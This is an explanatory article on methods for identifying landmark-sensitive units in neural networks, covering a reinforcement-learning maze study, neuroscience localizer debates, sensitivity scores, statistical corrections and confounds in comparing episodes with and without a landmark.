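# Finding landmark-sensitive units in a neural network by comparing activity with and without the landmark

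## What the method is and the questions it tries to answer

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a choice of action, through a long series of small calculations. A researcher can find which parts of a trained network respond to a particular object by recording the network's internal activity with the object in the input, recording it again with the object removed, and ranking the parts by how much their activity differs. The object is often a landmark (some papers say "cue"), which is a noticeable thing that can guide behaviour.

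Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents to find an invisible target in a square arena where every wall was white except a pink one that blocked a shortcut. At 36 points during training, they froze a copy of each agent's network and ran it through 50 episodes (attempts at reaching the target) with the pink wall and 50 without it, using the same 50 starting positions and headings. They recorded 64 elements of the network at every time step and scored each one by how much its activity differed between the two sets of episodes. Some elements behaved almost identically with and without the wall, while others changed a great deal. Sorting the 64 scores from highest to lowest puts the elements most likely to be sensitive to the pink wall at the top.

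### Units, layers and policies

Each of the 64 elements is a unit, which other papers call a node or a neuron. In the simplest kind of network a unit takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The single number that comes out is the unit's activation:

$$a_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here the $x_j$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_i$ is a constant offset and $f$ is the curve. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the network does its task well. Nobody specifies what unit 17 should do, so researchers have to investigate what it does.

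A layer is a group of units that process the same inputs in parallel. The agent in the pink-wall maze has 12 sight lines, and each returns the distance to the wall it hits plus two numbers that code the wall's colour, so the first layer receives 36 numbers per time step. Each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. Networks that process images usually have convolutional layers, in which many units apply the same small filter at different positions in the image. The grid of units that share one filter is a channel, and researchers often score whole channels.

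A recurrent layer receives its own activations from the previous time step along with the current input. This gives the network a memory, so an agent that has just turned away from the pink wall can still have activity that depends on having faced it. Liu and Borisyuk recorded from a type of recurrent layer called a "gated recurrent unit", which is a whole layer and not a unit in the sense used here. After that layer, the network splits into two branches, the critic and the actor. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. The actor produces the policy, which turns observations into probabilities for each possible action. In this maze, the actions are a small turn left, a small turn right, a step forward and staying put.

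With this vocabulary the comparison itself is short to write down. The contrast of unit $i$ is

$$c_i = a_i(\text{landmark present}) - a_i(\text{landmark absent})$$

and a sensitivity score is any number that summarises a unit's contrast over the recordings, so that the researcher can rank units or apply a threshold.

### From single cells to brain scans

Neurophysiologists compared neural activity with and without a stimulus long before anyone trained a deep network. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) placed fine tungsten electrodes in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and shone spots of light on the retina for about a second at a time. Even when the light did not change, the cells fired between about 0.1 and 10 impulses a second, and this maintained activity served as the baseline. Light on some patches of the retina raised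 a cell's firing rate, while light on other patches lowered it, often with a burst once the light went off. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, each for two to nine hours.

A contrast of zero means only that a particular stimulus, shown in a particular way, made no difference. Hubel and Wiesel found that for most cells, a spot of light large enough to cover the whole responsive area had no effect, because the area's excitatory and inhibitory patches cancelled out. One cell fired strongly to a vertical slit of light but did not respond to the same slit when it was horizontal. They used "inhibition" only to describe the drop in firing they saw, since it could equally come from a loss of excitation further upstream. Similarly, a unit's contrast in a network may arise entirely in an earlier layer.

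Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, let researchers apply the comparison to the whole brain at once, though each measured point (a voxel) averages over hundreds of thousands of cells. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, showed people faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that was significantly more active for faces. They then marked out that area in each person separately and ran new tests inside it. A set of contrasting stimuli used to select brain regions or units for further tests is called a localizer. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, wrote that the 1997 paper's impact came less from its particular findings than from its method and the picture of the mind that came out of it.

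Localizers identify brain regions or network units by their function instead of their location. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, pointed out that regions with the same function sit in somewhat different places in different people, so averaging over fixed coordinates blurs each region with its neighbours. The problem is more extreme in artificial networks. Two networks trained from different random weights may solve the maze equally well while unit 17 does unrelated things in each, so a researcher who wants comparable units across networks has to find them by function.

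Saxe and colleagues also insisted on choosing the region with one set of data and testing it with another. They called one common shortcut "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher searches for the voxel with the largest predicted difference and then presents that same difference as the finding. Noise that helped get the voxel selected also inflates the result. A researcher makes the same mistake by picking the ten highest-scoring units out of thousands and reporting their contrast on the same episodes used to select them.

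A localizer can also be the first step in finding out what a region responds to. Saxe and colleagues describe an experiment by Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher, who had found a patch of cortex that responded much more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. That contrast could not establish whether the patch was responding to the furniture or the room, so Epstein and Kanwisher ran a second experiment with furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture rearranged at random without a room. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, so the spatial layout alone was enough to explain the response.

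### The assumption behind subtraction

Subtracting one recording from another makes sense if the two conditions differ in only one thing. This requires two assumptions, which fail in different ways.

One requirement is that the inputs differ only in whether they contain the landmark. The pink-wall maze fails this requirement because removing the wall also opens the shortcut, and an agent that takes the shortcut has a different view from then on. Better stimuli can fix this, such as a matched pair of inputs built to be identical except for the landmark.

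The other assumption is that adding one component leaves the processing of everything else unchanged. Matching does not help here, because the assumption is about the system that receives the input. Neuroscientists call it pure insertion, and Friston, Price, Fletcher and colleagues (1996) argued in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* that brains violate it. They recommended factorial designs instead, in which the experimenter runs every combination of two or more factors and can measure whether the effect of one depends on another. In their example of object naming, a region in the lower temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and responded quite differently when they also retrieved the object's name. Name retrieval alone did not activate the region, so a subtraction designed to isolate name retrieval would have missed the region's involvement.

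The objection carries over to units directly. Let $L$ be 1 when the landmark is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $C$ do the same for some second circumstance, for instance whether the agent is at a point where it must choose a route. Four numbers describe the unit's average activation in the four combinations:

$$a = \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_C C + \beta_{LC}\, L C$$

The contrast is $\beta_L$ away from the choice point and $\beta_L + \beta_{LC}$ at the choice point. A researcher who records only at the choice point cannot separate the landmark's effect from the effect of the combination. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 except when the wall is present and a route must be chosen, where it is 0.9. The contrast is then 0.8 at the choice point and zero elsewhere. "Responds to the pink wall" describes this unit poorly, because it responds to the wall only when a route must be chosen.

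Such interactions are likely in artificial networks because $f$ is usually nonlinear. With the common choice $f(z)=\max(0,z)$, a unit whose other inputs add up to a large negative number has zero activation with or without the wall. If the other inputs add up to a number close to zero or above, the same wall raises the activation.

*Imaging neuroscience* (Friston, 1998) gives a hypothetical case that shows most clearly how the interaction affects a region's label. A visual area is more active for words than for strings of false letters, so researchers might call it a "word-form area". But people silently name words as they read them, and the extra activity could be the area's response to any letter string, amplified by signals from regions that handle the sound of the word. Without those signals, the difference might vanish.

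A similar argument arose a decade later over localizers. Friston, Rotshtein, Geng and colleagues (2006), in *A critique of functional localisers*, described a localizer scan as a few cells from a factorial design that nobody ran in full. Saxe and colleagues defended localizers partly on practical grounds. Scanner time is limited, and every added condition leaves fewer observations for the conditions that matter, so they preferred to combine a factorial experiment with an independent localizer. Friston and Henson (2006) replied in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* that using a separate localizer means assuming that a region's selectivity is the same in every context. They also said that a study of one selected region cannot show that the response is specific to it, because unexamined regions may respond in the same way. For example, faces also produce stronger activity than objects in occipital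 and superior temporal areas, although non-experts tend to name only the fusiform area.

For artificial networks, the critics have the stronger case in most of this dispute. Extra conditions usually take only some computing time, and no volunteer has to spend longer in a scanner, so the practical case against factorial designs is weak. Recording every unit in a layer is hardly more work than recording five, which makes it easy to check whether a response is specific. But fresh data are still needed, at least to report how large the contrast is in the units it was used to select. Friston and Henson do not really dispute this, since they propose using the localizing contrast to find voxels and then testing other effects there.

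### Three claims about a unit

Saxe and colleagues favoured naming brain regions, on the understanding that "a name is a tool, not a conclusion". Someone who calls a unit a landmark unit may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim about a unit is that it responds to the landmark, meaning its activation changes when the landmark appears. A contrast measured on matched pairs is direct evidence for this, but only for the inputs and contexts the researcher tried.

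A different claim is that the unit carries information about the landmark, so that someone could tell from the activation alone whether the landmark was there. A difference in averages does not guarantee this. If a unit's activation varies widely from step to step for other reasons, its average may shift when the wall appears while any single reading remains nearly useless. Many units together can also carry this information when each one's contrast is too small to notice. Liu and Borisyuk give a formal definition for whole layers. A layer of $n$ units represents a feature $x$ with $d$ components if some mapping $\phi:\mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^d$ takes the layer's activations to $x$. This definition can be met even if no later part of the network computes the mapping. Philosophers attach further conditions to the word "encodes".

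The third claim is that the network uses the information. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, it could respond to the pink wall, and a researcher could tell from its activation every time whether the wall was present, but the unit would have no effect on where the agent goes. The claim also depends on which output the researcher means, because the maze agent's recurrent layer feeds both branches. A unit there might affect the critic's estimate of future reward without changing the policy.

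Getting evidence that a network uses its landmark-sensitive units requires intervening on them, which is far easier in a network than in a brain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical account of methods for interpreting networks, that researchers can measure and alter every element of a deep learning model exactly.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a unit's signal. The researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, to its average or to a value from another input, then measures how the network's output changes. If the network relies on the signal, removing it should change the output.

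Resampling, also called activation patching, replaces activations with those the network produced on another chosen input. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It also tests whether the network uses a unit, and with a matched pair of mazes it can link that use to the landmark, because the researcher can give the unit its activation from the maze with the wall while the agent is in the maze without it.

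A probe is a simple model trained to predict a feature of the input, such as whether the pink wall is present, from a layer's activations. It tests whether the activations contain information about that feature, but it can succeed even when those activations have no influence on the agent's behaviour.

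## How a landmark-sensitivity score is calculated

The calculation starts from two tables of activations, one recorded with the landmark and one without it. Each row is a unit and each column is a recording, which may be a single image or a whole episode. An episode lasts many time steps, so the researcher first reduces each unit's activity to one number per episode, usually the average over the time steps.

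The simplest score is the raw mean difference. If $\bar a_{i,1}$ is unit $i$'s average over the recordings with the landmark and $\bar a_{i,0}$ is its average over the recordings without it, then

$$D_i = \bar a_{i,1} - \bar a_{i,0}$$

Units can be ranked by the absolute value of $D_i$, but units in the same layer need not share a scale. With the curve $f(z)=\max(0,z)$, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would make its raw difference ten times larger without changing the network's output.

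### Four invented units

Dividing the difference by the unit's usual spread removes the scale. The result is d' ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which deals with how well an observer can tell a signal from noise:

$$d'_i = \frac{\bar a_{i,1}-\bar a_{i,0}}{\sqrt{(s_{i,1}^2+s_{i,0}^2)/2}}$$

Here $s_{i,1}$ and $s_{i,0}$ are the unit's standard deviations in the two conditions. In a frozen network, the same input with the same history produces the same activation every time, so the spread comes from the variety of positions, headings and actions in the recordings. A researcher who records from a single spot will usually get a smaller standard deviation, and so a larger d', for the same unit.

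Another common score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Suppose someone has to guess from one unit's activation whether the landmark is present, and guesses "yes" whenever the activation is above some threshold. Each threshold has a hit rate, which is the share of landmark recordings above it, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of the other recordings above it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random recording with the landmark has a higher activation than a random recording without it, counting ties as half:

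$$\mathrm{AUC}_i = P(a_{i,1} > a_{i,0}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_{i,1} = a_{i,0})$$

An AUC of 0.5 means chance-level separation, and 1 means perfect separation. A unit whose activation reliably drops when the landmark appears has an AUC near 0, so a ranking should use the distance from 0.5. If the activations in both conditions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, then $\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

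The numbers in this table are invented, and the AUC values for units A, B and C assume normal distributions.

| Unit | Average with landmark | Average without | Raw difference | d' | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| C | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Unit A has a standard deviation of 0.2 and unit B has one of 4. B's raw difference is five times A's, but A's d' is four times B's. Both d' and the AUC are better evidence than the raw difference that a unit carries information about the landmark. The raw difference matters more for what reaches the next layer, but only in combination with the unit's outgoing weights.

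Unit C has a standard deviation of 1.5 because its activation depends heavily on where the agent stands. In every matched pair, though, it is about 0.3 higher with the landmark. A paired score takes the difference within each pair first and then divides the average difference by the spread of the differences:

$$\bar\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(a_{i,1,k}-a_{i,0,k}\big), \qquad d_{\text{paired},i} = \frac{\bar\Delta_i}{s_{\Delta,i}}$$

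Pairing leaves the average difference at 0.3 and changes only the spread. The variance of the differences is $s_\Delta^2 = s_1^2 + s_0^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_0$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two activations in a pair. For unit C, $\rho$ is 0.9994, so almost all the variation due to position cancels. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the paired score is 0.3/0.05 = 6. Without pairing, a researcher would need about 390 recordings per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

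A paired score of 6 is strong evidence that unit C responds to the landmark. But C's AUC is only 0.56, so its activation is of little use for detecting the landmark when the agent's position is unknown. A probe could do better by combining C with a unit that tracks only position, even though the position unit has zero contrast.

Unit D rises from 2.0 to 3.0 when the landmark is on the left and falls to 1.0 when it is on the right. If the recordings contain equal numbers of each, the changes cancel and every score in the table misses it. Pairing does not help either, because the paired differences also average zero. The researcher can score left and right separately, or average the sizes of the differences:

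$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|a_{i,1,k}-a_{i,0,k}\big|$$

Unit D then scores 1.0. But chance variation no longer cancels out, so a unit whose paired differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 still scores about 0.24. Liu and Borisyuk's score also compares activity by position, using heatmaps of each unit's activity across the arena.

The score depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after the two conditions are compared. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looked for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It took the absolute value of each activation before the comparison, following *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024). That works for units whose activity grows in size,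 but a unit that switches from −2 to +2 gets a difference of zero.

### Averages and peaks in a channel

A channel in a convolutional layer has a separate activation at every position in its grid, so the calculation also needs a way to combine them into one score. Averaging can hide a strong local response. Suppose a channel has a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 positions, and the landmark raises the activation at one of them from 0 to 5.5. The channel's average rises by only 5.5/256, or about 0.02. Another channel that rises by 0.05 everywhere, perhaps because the image with the landmark is slightly brighter, would rank higher even though it doesn't respond specifically to the landmark.

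Taking each channel's peak before subtracting avoids this dilution but can miss the landmark's effect. The peak rises by the full 5.5 if the rest of the channel is at zero, but it doesn't change if another part of the image already drives the channel to 6. With a matched pair, subtracting position by position and then taking the largest difference is safer, because the result is 5.5 in both cases.

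Peaks also pick up more noise. The largest of 256 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected peak grows with the size of the grid. A researcher should therefore compare a peak with those that noise produces on a grid of the same size. Averaging over time dilutes a response just as averaging over space does. If the agent faces the wall for 5 of an episode's 200 time steps, a response of 1.0 during those steps raises the episode average by 0.025.

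### How far published measures disagree

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared selectivity measures on the same units of AlexNet, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) while it processed 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. They asked which object category, if any, each unit was selective for.

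One of their measures was class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which divides a difference in averages by the sum of the same averages:

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation for photographs in category $A$, and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average for all other photographs. This formula gives 0.11 for both of the invented units, A and B, although the raw difference and d' rank them in opposite orders. Precision is the share of a unit's top-activating photographs, usually the top 60, that belong to one category. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best threshold.

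These measures often gave different results. Unit 31 in layer fc7 had the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit, 0.94 out of 1, but a precision of only 0.11 on its top 100 photographs. In the same layer, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across units, CCMAS correlated at 0.38 with precision and at 0.14 with informedness. One unit had nearly equal CCMAS scores for maypoles (0.813) and chainsaws (0.808), but its precision was highest for orangutans.

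Gale and colleagues trace much of this to zero outputs. Many units output exactly zero for most photographs, so $\mu_{\neg A}$ is tiny and the ratio approaches 1 almost regardless of how the unit responds to category $A$. A unit that responds to one photograph of a category and to nothing else gets a perfect CCMAS of 1. Zeros distort the AUC downward. If a unit is silent in every recording without the landmark and active in one in ten with it, its AUC is only 0.55, even though any activity would prove that the landmark was there.

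Unit 1199 in the layer fc6 is a striking example. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which would make it a butterfly detector by a standard from earlier work. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and another 72 monarch photographs produced no activation. At the threshold with the best informedness (0.82), more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something other than a monarch.

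That last figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because there were about 580 other photographs for every monarch. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of those other photographs passed the threshold, so the unit would separate the two groups quite well in a test with equal numbers of each. Gale and colleagues are right that "object detector" is a misleading label for a unit in a network that has to pick monarchs out of a thousand categories, but a maze agent that sees the pink wall half the time has a much easier problem.

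Averages and AUCs are also less reliable when the landmark is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for how well a concept describes a unit. In one test, they randomly relabeled half the inputs containing the concept as not containing it. A score that distinguishes the right concept from an overly narrow one should fall. The mean difference fell noticeably for only 60% of units, and the AUC as defined above (which they call inverse AUC) for 53%. The Pearson correlation between activation and label did so for 99%.

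For example, suppose a unit's activation is 1 whenever the landmark is present, which happens in one input in a thousand, and 0 otherwise. Removing half the landmark labels lowers the mean difference from 1 to 0.9995. If the landmark is present in half the inputs, the same change lowers it to 0.67. An experiment with equal numbers of recordings with and without the landmark is therefore mostly safe from this problem. The problem returns if the researcher scores individual time steps by whether the wall is in view.

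### How many units pass by chance

Ranking units by score does not set a cutoff for which ones count as sensitive. Many researchers therefore convert each score to a p-value, the probability of a contrast at least that large if the landmark made no difference, and keep the units with p-values below 0.05. Even if no unit is sensitive, this rule flags about 5% of them, which is about 3 of 64 units, or about 1,638 of 32,768 in a layer with 128 channels of 256 positions each.

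*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. In an uncorrected analysis of 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activity correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found voxels that appeared to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of tests.

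The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The threshold becomes about 0.0008 for 64 units and 0.0000015 for 32,768. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, so it usually keeps more units. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a paper on interpretable machine learning for genetic sequences, notes that this limit is guaranteed when the tests are independent or positively dependent.

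A small contrast can produce a small p-value if there are enough recordings. For $n$ recordings in each condition, the standard test statistic is $t = d'\sqrt{n/2}$. Unit B has a d' of 0.25, so its $t$ is 1.25 with 50 recordings per condition, which is far from significant, and about 4 with 500, which is highly significant. The number of units that pass the test therefore depends partly on how long the recording ran.

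A fixed quota avoids that dependence, but it can't show how many units are sensitive. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the 1% of units with the highest $t$. On a layer of 32,768 units, that rule selects 327 whether the number of sensitive units is zero or ten thousand. It is still a fine way to choose which units to ablate.

Shuffling the labels shows what scores to expect when the landmark makes no difference. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "with" and "without" to the recordings, recalculates every unit's score, and repeats this many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a unit a score at least as extreme as its real one, then

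$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1s keep the p-value above zero, but they also limit how small it can be. With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so none of 64 units could pass the Bonferroni threshold, however strongly it responded. *SeqMaestro* uses 100,000 shuffles, or more if the smallest possible p-value is too close to the threshold. It also describes a correction by Westfall and Young that keeps only the smallest p-value across all units in each shuffle, then compares each real p-value with the distribution of those smallest values. Since each shuffle moves whole recordings and keeps the units together, the correction accounts for correlations between units.

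The researcher has to shuffle whole episodes rather than time steps. An agent that sees the wall at one step will probably see it at the next, so 50 episodes of 200 steps give 10,000 measurements but far fewer independent observations. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* treated dependent measurements as independent, and suspected that another 36% did. If the episodes are matched in pairs, a valid shuffle swaps the labels within a pair, which flips the sign of that pair's difference. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

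Splitting the recordings from one condition gives a more direct noise floor. The researcher randomly divides the recordings made without the landmark into two groups, then scores one against the other as if one group had been recorded with the landmark. This split is especially useful for scores based on peaks or absolute differences, which are above zero even for an insensitive unit. The groups should be as large as those in the real comparison, because smaller groups give noisier averages and raise the floor.

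Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a version of this check. They split their sentence pairs in half and selected the top 1% of units separately on each half. Averaged across seven models, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on which of the 67 grammatical phenomena was tested. The researchers then repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them relabelled "ungrammatical", and the overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly the 1% that two random selections would share. This is good evidence that the original selections did not just contain units with unusually large or variable activations.

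None of these checks can show that training produced the sensitivity. Random weights pass on some of the difference between a pink wall and a white one, so many units in an untrained network will also have real contrasts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. A unit that doesn't exceed this baseline may still respond to the landmark, but its response isn't evidence that the network learned anything about the landmark.

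### Selecting and testing on different recordings

Saxe and colleagues' warning against "voxel-sniffing" applies to any ranked list of units, and the size of the bias can be calculated. Suppose 64 units are insensitive to the landmark, and each unit's activity has a standard deviation of 1 across episodes. If each unit is recorded in 50 episodes with the landmark and 50 without, the difference between its two means will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of the 64 differences will average about 0.47, although the same unit's expected difference in new episodes is zero.

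Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how badly using the same data for selection and testing can distort results. They selected voxels using all the data from a brain-imaging experiment, then split the data into a training half and a test half. Their classifier appeared to identify both which objects people were looking at and which task they were doing, with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well on random numbers, because the voxel selection had already used the test half. When they selected voxels without the test half, accuracy dropped to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the objects fell to about 75%, which was a real effect.

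Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region with a properly corrected comparison of A with D, then compared A with B in the same data. They found a false difference between A and B, significant at the 5% level, in 20 of 100 simulations, four times as many as expected. This happened because the selection had favoured voxels with high noise in A. Of the 134 brain-imaging papers they checked from five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind, although they did not think all those papers' main claims were wrong.

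Selecting units on the contrast between pink and white walls also biases any comparison of pink with green in the same episodes. If there are too few recordings to set some aside for testing, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher holds out one part at a time, repeats the whole selection on the rest, and tests the chosen units on the held-out part.

It is usually easy to record more episodes from an artificial network, but the test episodes need new starting positions and headings. A frozen network run again with the same starting positions, headings and random seed repeats every activation exactly, including any chance activity that put a unit at the top of the list.

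## Comparing episodes with and without the landmark in a freely moving agent

In a maze, an agent's actions affect what input its network receives next. Liu and Borisyuk recorded from agents that were walking freely, so the pink wall affected where the agents went as well as what they saw. This makes their landmark score harder to interpret, because a difference in a unit's activity could come from either effect.

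Liu and Borisyuk built the maze with human navigators in mind. In a test called the Dual Solutions Paradigm, experimenters lead people through a maze along a fixed route, then count how often they take shortcuts when finding their own way. Earlier research found that people from Padua, which has winding streets, were generally better at using cues and had a more map-like knowledge of their surroundings than people from Salt Lake City, which has a regular street grid. Liu and Borisyuk wanted to model how the place where someone learns to navigate could produce such differences, so they trained agents in mazes that varied in how often a shortcut was open.

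### The maze and the agents

The arena is 300 units on each side. A long wall separates the main area from a 50-unit-deep corridor along the top edge, and the target is in the top-right corner. The agent starts somewhere below the corridor, facing a random direction. It can always reach the corridor by a longer route through an entrance. It can also take a shortcut through the long wall, unless the landmark, a pink wall, is blocking it.

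Each turn is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and each step forward is 10 units. The only reward is 1 for reaching the target. An episode ends when the agent reaches the target or after 200 steps. The first version of the paper, from 2024, describes a purple wall and one colour number per sight line, for a total of 24 inputs. The March 2025 revision has the pink wall and a second colour number per sight line, for a total of 36.

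Liu and Borisyuk recorded from the recurrent layer because it holds the agent's memory and is the last layer that the actor and the critic share. They trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

Each agent trained with a fixed probability $p$ that the shortcut was open in any episode. The pink wall was present in nine out of ten episodes with $p = 0.1$ and in only two out of ten with $p = 0.8$. A higher $p$ therefore gave an agent more practice with the shortcut and less exposure to the landmark.

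An untrained agent finds the target only by chance, and it does so sooner when the shortcut is often open. To compare agents fairly, Liu and Borisyuk measured training from the point when an agent's average episode first dropped below 180 steps, then trained it for another 6 million steps. All the agents soon learned the long way round. They differed much more in whether they used the shortcut when it was open. By the end of training, agents with $p = 0.1$ took it in about half of the open episodes, while agents with $p$ of 0.3 or more took it almost every time.

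### Turning two maps into one score

Liu and Borisyuk laid a 30 by 30 grid over the arena. At each grid point, they averaged each unit's activation over the time steps the agent had spent nearby, giving more weight to steps when the agent was closer. This produced two maps per unit, one from the 50 episodes with the shortcut closed and one from the 50 with it open. They standardised the maps to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and defined the unit's landmark sensitivity as the absolute difference between the two.

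Ignoring the sign of the difference is reasonable here because a unit seems as likely to signal something by falling below its average as by rising above it. When they sorted the maps from all their agents into 12 clusters, the clusters came in pairs that were near mirror images, with one high where the other was low, and both members of a pair were about equally common.

In the earlier version, the two maps counted as clearly distinct if the score was above 21. The revised version lowers this cutoff to 20. The cutoff was chosen by looking at examples, and there is no noise floor to compare it against.

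The paper does not say how 900 differences, one per grid point, become a single number, but the size of the scores narrows it down. Two standardised maps cannot differ by more than 2 per grid point on average, so 20 cannot be an average. If it were a sum, the maps would differ by about 0.02 per point, which nobody could see. The ordinary Euclidean distance between the maps does fit. If $m_{i,1}$ and $m_{i,0}$ are unit $i$'s maps with and without the wall, each standardised separately, the score would be

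$$S_i = \sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{900}\big(m_{i,1}(g)-m_{i,0}(g)\big)^2} = \sqrt{1800\,(1-r_i)}$$

where $r_i$ is the correlation between the two maps. On this reading, a score of 20 corresponds to a correlation of 0.78, and two completely unrelated maps would score about 42. A unit that just passes the cutoff would still have much the same layout of activity in both conditions.

A more serious problem is that standardisation can hide a unit's response to the landmark. Because a recurrent layer has memory, the pink wall could raise a unit's activation by the same amount everywhere in the arena. If each map has its own mean subtracted, this rise disappears and the unit scores zero. If both maps share one mean and one standard deviation, the rise remains, and a rise as large as the unit's usual variation across the arena would give a Euclidean distance of about 27, well above the cutoff. Liu and Borisyuk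 write that heatmaps have zero mean and unit variance, which suggests that they standardised each one separately, but they don't say so.

They mention comparing average activations as an alternative, but say they preferred maps because the differences are easy to see. When the maps are standardised separately, though, the two scores pick out different units. Comparing averages detects a uniform rise in activity but misses a unit whose activity only moves from one corner to another. The map score detects the move but misses the uniform rise, so it could miss the most obvious kind of landmark unit, one that switches on whenever the shortcut is closed.

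### Sensitivity fell before it rose

The average score fell early in training, while the agents were learning basic navigation, and then recovered. The fall was deeper for higher $p$. Even at $p = 0.2$, where agents still had the pink wall in four episodes out of five, the dip was more like the one at $p = 0.8$ than the one at $p = 0.1$.

Later the order reversed. As agents approached 100% shortcut use, their average scores converged on roughly 23 regardless of $p$, while agents with low $p$, which used the shortcut less, had lower scores. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that frequent exposure keeps a landmark's representation stable, but the challenge of navigating with the landmark eventually makes it stronger than exposure alone can. They predict a similar reversal in people. Inexperienced navigators from Salt Lake City, where mountains are always in view, should know landmarks better than inexperienced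 navigators from Padua, but among experienced navigators, the Paduans should know them better.

An average of 23 is above the cutoff, so most of the 64 units in a well-trained agent probably count as landmark-sensitive. The score therefore has not isolated a small group of specialized units.

Noise may partly explain the early dip. Liu and Borisyuk also measured each map's roughness by averaging the standard deviation within every 5 by 5 patch, and roughness dropped sharply over the same early period. Two rough maps will differ more than two smooth ones even if the wall has no effect, so a fall in roughness could lower the landmark score by itself. Comparing one half of the closed episodes with the other half at each checkpoint would show how much of the dip this explains. The fall in roughness might not explain why the dip deepens with $p$, since smoother maps were linked to better basic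 navigation for every $p$.

### What else changes when the wall goes

Removing the pink wall changes how far the agent can see as well as the colours it sees. A sight line that used to stop at the wall now crosses the corridor and hits the white outer wall. The extra distance is about 50 units if the line is perpendicular to the pink wall, and about 100 if it is 60 degrees from perpendicular. A network unit that responds only to distance, whether a barrier is pink or white, can therefore have a large contrast.

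The agent also moves differently when the shortcut is open. At a grid point just below the shortcut, a trained agent in an open episode is usually about to go through, so it is facing the gap. In a closed episode, it is more likely to be on its way to the entrance and facing along the wall. Because the maps average over all headings, a unit that tracks only heading will have different values at this point in the two maps.

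Coverage is uneven too. An agent that always takes the open shortcut rarely visits the long way round, so the values at those grid points in the map for open episodes come from a handful of visits or from activity recorded some distance away. Training makes this worse, because a good agent finishes quickly and keeps to a few efficient paths. Crossing the whole arena takes only 30 forward moves, whereas a lost agent wanders for 200 steps.

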